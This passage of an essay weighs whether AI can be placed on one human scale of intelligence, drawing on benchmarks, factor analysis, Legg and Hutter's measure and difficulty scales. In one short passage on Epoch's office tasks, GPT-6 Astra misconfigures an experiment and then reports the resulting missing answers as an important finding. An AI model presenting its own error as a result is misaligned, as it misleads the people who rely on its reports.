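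METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its task lengths on the times of skilled professionals in software, machine learning and security, who have about five years of experience on average. This measure compares AI with only one kind of capable person, so it shows steady progress but not where AI stands in the human range.

The other main defence of the chart was that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. Language models know vastly more than any person, including many methods for solving problems, and this hides how poorly they reason. On this view, models crossed the human range slowly because they were adding knowledge, which raises performance less than intelligence does, so tiny differences between brains could still separate idiots from geniuses.

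The commenter who proposed this explanation suggested measuring intelligence by how few examples a learner needs, and people do need far fewer than AI. For example, a person improves much more from 1,000 games of chess than a program does. Others replied that nobody has tried hard to build programs that learn from few games, because a program can easily play more games against itself, and that game-playing networks are perhaps a thousand or more times smaller than a brain. The first commenter also had doubts about the explanation, and wondered whether intelligence is distinct from knowing how to solve problems.

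The explanation that AI's knowledge stands in for reasoning has held up better than the one based on imitation. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who noted that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, far more than one person can master. In 2025, every system failed the hardest question at the Olympiad, whose problems require little more than school mathematics. But the proof also required seeing which parts of that number theory fit together, and Claude contributed a crucial part of the answer, which is hard to describe as knowledge standing in for reasoning.

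One commenter had asked whether it was too soon to call the chart a mistake. The commenter wrote that the best models barely reasoned in December 2024, that two of them had Olympiad gold eight months later, and that Einstein's level might be a couple of years away. That forecast was good for mathematics.

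## How uneven AI abilities are

AI has an uneven profile. Its results in mathematics are at or beyond the top of the human range, but models of the same generation do some things worse than an untrained adult. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick 2026), a blog post by a business school professor, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work that people do on computers. Mollick considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost AGI by that standard, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

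### Two tests of research taste

Forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own development depend heavily on its research taste. Two tests from 2026 measured different parts of this skill and gave opposite results.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems of the kind AI laboratories work on. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding program, the same for every model, carried them out. Each run could use up to 40 hours of an H100, a powerful AI chip. The score is a multiplier on computation, so a model that gets as far as the best expert attempt on a problem with half the computing time for experiments scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human attempts. The study had only 24 experts, about three per problem, and the margin of error ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was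 probably better than those experts, but perhaps only slightly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored AI-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers preferred the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, did so 60% of the time, and the rest were close to the 50% that guessing would give.

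The 77% figure slightly overstates how well the researchers did, because it covers only the clear cases. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The test measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points where it disagreed with them.

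Some of the models' errors had little to do with science. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the other 74 pairs but on only about four of these 18, far fewer than guessing would give. Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models' written justifications suggest that they still based 42% of their choices on the question in pairs like these, compared with 5% in the others. Models did 17 percentage points better on these pairs when the prompt left out the question.

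Reinforcement learning works only where someone can check the answer. This plausibly explains the opposite results, because a computer can score an experiment's outcome but not how promising a proposal is.

### Hard problems and office work

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows a similar contrast. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. The model got 98% of them right, for less than three dollars per problem.

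In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work from their own office at Epoch AI. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong and colleagues graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that the AI could take over the task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score, 65%.

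GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 made errors that a physicist would not expect from something that solves research problems. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics.

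The criteria that AI met may be the easy ones, so the 65% does not mean that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job. But the choice of tasks lowers the score. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the test contains only work that AI had not yet mastered. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that both of these newer models also fell short of the standard.

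Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a blogger's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the errors in both the office tasks and the research proposals.

### Unfamiliar games and housework

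AI weaknesses can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules. According to R&D World, people could solve every game when the test came out, but no leading model scored above 1%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, using OpenAI software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's designers had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

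AI is further behind at physical work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in rooms it had not seen.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the most successes, 61 in 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But across 90 attempts to put a dish in a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

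Most adults could do either chore on the first attempt, though with their own hands. A fairer human baseline would be a person controlling the same robot by writing code, who might also drop a lot of dishes. The result still matters for when AI can do what people do, because employers care whether the dishes get into the rack.

The gap is closing in robotics too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second in its index, ahead of every system built specially for robots. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

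### How psychologists find a general factor

In people, strengths tend to go together. If AI's strengths did too, a high score in mathematics would be a reason to expect a high score at housework. Psychologists measure this tendency with factor analysis, which explains many correlations by a few underlying quantities. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, with these correlations between the scores:

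| | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

All six are positive. The simplest explanation is a single factor that influences every test, some more than others. The strength of that influence is the test's loading, the correlation between the test and the factor. If one factor is the only thing two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings:

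correlation of A and B = loading of A × loading of B

We can therefore calculate the loadings from the correlations. Multiplying vocabulary's correlation with reasoning (0.56) by its correlation with memory (0.40), then dividing by the correlation between reasoning and memory (0.35), gives 0.64. The reasoning and memory loadings cancel, so 0.64 is the square of vocabulary's loading, which is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for reasoning, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for memory.

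As a check, using arithmetic in place of memory gives the same answer for vocabulary (0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64). If the two answers were far apart, one factor would not be enough.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. The average here is (0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25) ÷ 4, or about 44%. In real test batteries, it is usually between 40% and 50%. The rest of the variance is specific to a test or a group of tests, or is noise.

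Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible, including the noise. On the four tests above it would give 57% instead of 44%, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### The same analysis on AI models

For AI, models take the place of people, and benchmarks (standard tests for AI) the place of mental tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captures about half the variance in benchmark scores. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, including those for science, programming and competition mathematics. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the pattern look more regular than it is. A separate analysis by Epoch AI, using only benchmarks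 with at least five models in common, found a similar pattern. The median correlation between model rankings was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

Other researchers have found anything from one factor to three, evidently depending on which models and tests they included. David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. But the leaderboard used only a few tests, and many of its entries were modified copies of the same models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) tested 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard Ilić used, and warn that such scores contain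 a lot of measurement noise.

The choice of models matters most because they come from different years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes release dates in its analysis of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Progress over time can produce a strong common factor from unrelated abilities. Suppose developers raise models' translation and geometry scores by one point a year each, through separate work. Among models released on the same date, scores on each test have an SD of half a point, and a model's score on one test doesn't predict its score on the other. If models from several years are pooled, the two scores will still be strongly correlated, because newer models tend to do better on both tests.

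- Over four years of releases, the date adds 4² ÷ 12 = 1.33 to the variance of each score, and individual differences add 0.5² = 0.25. The two tests then correlate at 1.33 ÷ 1.58 = 0.84.
- Among models from a single year, the date adds only 1² ÷ 12 = 0.083, and the correlation drops to 0.25.

Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age, so psychologists compare people of the same age. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI models pose the same problem, because those released years apart differ on almost any task.

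Even without the effect of dates, a common factor in benchmark scores has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, all the scores depend on a single ability, so improving it raises them all. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both cases would produce almost the same benchmark scores.

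Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent case in a small second component, which mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Those models were unusually good at operating computers and weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics, which would fit Anthropic having concentrated on coding. The component was barely distinguishable from noise, but later models show the same kind of specialisation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's index. It scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, even though Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score.

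The differences between the leading models are small. The best models' overall scores have lately risen by about 19 points a year, so a model three points behind the best is about two months behind. The leading models are much more like one another than any of them is like a person.

### What a common factor cannot show

A factor computed from differences between models leaves out any weakness that all of them share, just as the human general factor leaves out the ability to talk, which nearly everyone has. No model got any laundry into the machine, for example, and a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with other tests.

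Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 on a mathematics test where people average 30, and 2, 4 and 6 on a household test where people average 95. Across the models, the two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variance. All three models still score far above the human average in mathematics and far below it on the household test.

A person's score on one test is a fair guide to their scores on others. Similarly, a model's mathematics score helps predict how it compares with other models at programming, but not how it compares with people at loading a dishwasher. The strong common factor in AI scores is therefore compatible with AI being much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, and it is little help in predicting when AI will have crossed the human range on everything.

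Benchmarks are a skewed sample of what people do. Hong and colleagues point out that test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, that they often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than from people, and that developers sometimes train models for particular tests. Epoch AI's first component captures half of the variance in that sample. It would probably capture less if benchmarks covered judgement, long projects and manual work in proportion to their share of ordinary jobs.

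### Scoring AI on the abilities psychologists distinguish

Another approach is to check AI against a list of human abilities. The best-known attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of factor analysis. The paper divides cognition into ten areas, such as general knowledge, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means matching a well-educated adult in all of them.

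GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5's points were spread very unevenly. It got all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for visual processing, and none for storing new long-term memories.

The separate scores are more informative than the total, which depends on the choice to weight ten areas equally. Each area is capped at 10 points, so a model gets no more credit for proving a famous conjecture than for competent school mathematics. Some scores are also out of date. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that the gap in reasoning about new problems has mostly closed.

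The score for memory is zero because a language model ordinarily keeps nothing once a session ends. Developers get around this by having models write notes for themselves, as in the humanoid test, where only notes and code carried over from practice. Whether such notes count as memory depends on what the score is used for. A person who forgot everything each night but kept excellent notes could do many jobs, though probably not one that depends on slowly acquired skill, such as folding laundry.

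## Whether one human scale can measure AI

The narrow-range claim places AI on the same scale of intelligence as the village idiot and Einstein. Language models can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't get laundry into a washing machine, so it is hard to say where on that scale AI belongs. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that using a single scale is a mistake.

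They reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that one could rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. The model concerns only order, but forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend on it, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity.

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that human level is a poor marker because people keep moving it. Mastery of chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, but it counted for much less after machines mastered the game. The marker is also vague, because nobody has settled how much skill at one task makes up for incompetence at another. It is also unclear why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. People do arithmetic slowly, forget much of what they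 learn and can hold only a few things in mind, and a scale built around human strengths gives these weaknesses little weight.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the matter can't be settled by a formula that weights different kinds of task and combines a system's results into one number. They say that if Model X puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

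This would matter less if one general ability lay behind all the tasks, because every sensible formula would then measure that same ability. They doubt that such an ability exists. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of processing but may have little to do with solving verbal puzzles. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because the link between puzzle-solving and wider abilities holds, at best, only for humans. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that doesn't show they have reached human level in general.

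Instead of ranking intelligences, they propose distinguishing familiar ones from strange ones. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, in its behavior or its underlying mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest so far. They expect a strange intelligence to combine superhuman results with errors that few people would make, so one absurd error is weak evidence about its other abilities. Similarly, we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions.

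The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems "savants" if they far exceed people in some areas and fall far short in others. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she puts today's language models in this group. They would have to become worse at many things to pass for a normal person, so anyone who expects AI that acts just like us to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

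Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that if intelligence had a single scale, AI would have to pass the human level on its way up, just as every hiker passes the three-quarter mark of a mountain whichever path they take. They object that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). Her list of common fallacies about AI included the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence and a person's lie on one continuum.

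### Why one scale works for people

Psychologists also have to choose tasks and weights when they build an IQ test, but the choice does little harm. Suppose two publishers each pick ten subtests, with none in common, and any two of the twenty correlate at 0.4. The correlation between the two total scores is then:

(10 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87

The publishers could choose entirely different subtests and still rank people in nearly the same order. If the subtests correlated with one another at only 0.05, the total scores would correlate at 0.34, and a person's rank would depend heavily on which publisher's test they took.

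A single scale therefore works for a group whose skills rise and fall together. Skills don't do this in a mixed group of people and AI systems, because the members who are best at mathematics are the worst at laundry. This is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that IQ does not carry over to AI.

### Two AI systems, two people and three skills

Suppose two people and two AI systems have these scores out of 100:

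| | Mathematics | Understanding a client | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| Newer AI | 98 | 50 | 10 |
| Anna | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 30 | 70 | 90 |

Three ways of weighting the skills give three different orders:

| Weights (mathematics, client, housework) | Older AI | Newer AI | Anna | Ben | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 | 53 | 70 | 63 | Anna, Ben, newer AI, older AI |
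| 70%, 20%, 10% | 51 | 80 | 75 | 44 | Newer AI, Anna, older AI, Ben |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 18 | 27 | 69 | 80 | Ben, Anna, newer AI, older AI |

Ben moves from last place to first, though his abilities don't change. The newer AI ranks third under two of the three weightings and first under the other, which is the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

However, part of the ranking is the same whatever the weights. The newer AI always ranks above the older one because it is better at all three skills, and Anna always ranks above the older AI for the same reason. Rescaling the scores, for example by adding easy questions to the mathematics test, doesn't change this as long as better performance still earns a higher score.

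The ranking is almost as secure when one AI leads on nearly every skill rather than all of them. Suppose the newer AI had scored 4 at housework, one point below the older AI. If the other two skills had equal weight, the older AI would rank higher only if housework had more than 96% of the total weight, which would be hard to defend. The arbitrariness of weights is therefore a strong objection to comparing AI with people, but a weak one to comparing an AI system with a much better one.

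It is also compatible with superintelligence. The usual definition requires AI to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, which can be checked task by task without weighting the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages because AI's architecture is so different from the brain's. That is a separate forecast, and AI's quick progress from failing unfamiliar games to mastering them is evidence against it.

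Weights are also less arbitrary when they are chosen for a purpose. Someone who wants to know when AI could replace workers can weight tasks by what employers pay for them, as Tom Davidson did in his takeoff forecast. But a task loses economic value once machines do it cheaply, so this measure of human level would keep shifting towards the tasks AI still does badly.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

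Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to derive the weights from mathematics. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or an exam: anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, according to rules that a computer could calculate. The measure includes every possible environment of this kind:

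intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58. An intelligent person prefers the simpler rule.

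Legg and Hutter say that their measure of intelligence allows direct comparisons between agents "on a single scale". Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, scores very low on it because it can play only chess, one complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that mostly repeats whatever action has worked best so far would score higher, because that helps a little in almost every environment.

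The scale still depends on the choice of reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, and on one machine A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B scores 0.106, and an agent with the opposite results scores 0.050. On a machine where A takes 5 bits and B takes 3, the two agents' scores are swapped.

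The weights can change only so much, because one machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. But a translator of only 10 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

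The measure is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can calculate K exactly in every case. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore approximated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but suspected that they might not score very high compared with some machine-learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

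The measure might even make the human range look narrow for reasons unrelated to brains. Einstein's advantage over an average person presumably lies mostly in complicated environments such as theoretical physics, which have tiny weights. Both would do well in the simplest environments, so the weights alone could make their scores very close.

### Scales of difficulty

Another approach is to rate the tasks rather than the systems. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. As on the Woodcock-Johnson scale, a model's ability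 is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

One advantage of the ability score is that it doesn't change with the mix of questions. Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the test repeated its hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on other models. The ADeLe Team, which created the scales, points out that Epoch AI's capability index does, so its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks arrive.

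The profiles also help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Given one question that GPT-4o had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, Zhou and colleagues' method gave the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time, or 83% on benchmarks the method had not seen. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, gives the method's accuracy as about 88%, which seems to be the same figure. It also reports that newer models are generally better than older ones, but not on every ability.

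However, the scales still depend partly on human ranks. Zhou and colleagues spaced the levels by a rule of thumb that each step up cuts the share of people who can answer a question to about a tenth, for example from one in 10 to one in 100. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked this rule against human results on school and reasoning tests.

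The steps between levels were very unequal. On the knowledge scales, each level cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 5. The factor was about 17 for attention and about 32 for volume, meaning how long a task takes. For comprehension it was close to 1, so questions rated as harder were barely harder for people. Going up three levels makes success about 130 times as rare on knowledge but about 33,000 times as rare on volume, so a model with the same number on both scales would not be equally exceptional by human standards.

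These factors are rough. Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the world's population would do on each question, based on the results of particular groups. When they tested this against known results, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 on an international school test. The scale for understanding other minds came out backwards, probably because it had too few hard questions.

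Difficulty scales are the best of these approaches for comparing AI with people, because they can show how far a system is above or below a given group on each skill. But they produce 18 numbers, and combining those into one would again require deciding how much weight to give each skill.

### When AI passes the village idiot

Without a single scale, the date when AI passes "the village idiot" depends on the task. In chess it came around 1957, when a program played like a beginner. On technical tests, AI reached the average person's level in December 2022, while at laundry it has not yet passed the village idiot.

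The narrow-range claim could still be true of each skill separately. Suppose AI takes three years to go from weak human to best human at any skill, but enters the human range in 2020 for one skill, 2026 for another and 2035 for a third. AI would then take 18 years, from 2020 to 2038, to cross the range on all three.

When AI can do a job depends on how the job combines skills. If the job needs all of them, AI can't do it until it has acquired the last one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability (2.25) exceeds the task's average demand (1.25), but the system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, average ability is the better guide.

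The two rules can give very different dates. Suppose the newer AI in the example above gains 10 points a year at understanding clients and at housework, and stays at 98 in mathematics. It could do a job that needs an average of 60 after just over a year, but it would take five years to be able to do a job that needs at least 60 in every skill.

The weakest-skill rule also changes who AI overtakes first. The newer AI will be better than Anna at everything after six years, when its housework passes 70. It needs eight years to be better than Ben at everything, although Ben is by far the weaker mathematician. The village idiot may be about as good at laundry as Einstein was. If laundry is the last skill AI learns, it will pass both of them at about the same time, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. But this would be because of the order in which AI learns skills, and it would happen even if the human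 range in physics were enormous.

Real jobs mostly fall between the two rules, because people and AI can divide the work, as Alpöge and Claude did for the Riemann proof. If AI does 80% of the hours in a job almost instantly, one person can do the work of five. Once AI can also do the other 20%, no person is needed. Employment could therefore change gradually for years and then abruptly, even if AI improves steadily. Governments would have some warning, but they would see AI that is brilliant at some tasks and useless at others, when they might expect AI that is mediocre at everything.

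### Why averages land in the human range

AI's uneven abilities could explain the long crossing times in chess and driving. In 2017 Scott Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that self-driving cars were already better than people at some things, such as reacting quickly and not getting lost, but worse at handling ice or animals on the road. Their average ability would then fall within the human range, where they seemed to be stuck. Long after Deep Blue's victory, chess programs still had weaknesses that people could exploit, and for a time a person and a program together played better than either alone.

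Alexander thought this was true but still found it puzzling. If a machine is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, it seems a strange coincidence that its average so often falls within the human range.

The most likely answer is that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance. A commenter called alexsloat suggested this in reply to a related question, about why a computer's brute force and a person's intuition so often turn out to be evenly matched. Nobody organises a match between humans and computers at compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win easily, or at charming voters, which it would have lost easily in 2017.

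A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose AI's lead over the average person is spread evenly across tasks, from −100 to +100 points, and the human range runs from −10 to +10. AI is then inside the human range on only 10% of tasks. If people compare AI with humans only when the gap is 20 points or less, AI is inside the human range in half of the comparisons.

Someone who looks for contests between people and machines may also overestimate how long AI typically takes to cross the human range. A crossing that takes forty years is forty times as likely to be under way at any given moment as one that takes a single year, so they will mostly notice the slow ones.

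The selection effect explains why close contests seem so common, but not why any particular contest lasted so long. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion, regardless of how people chose chess as a test. The effect is still a reason not to assume that other tasks will take as long.
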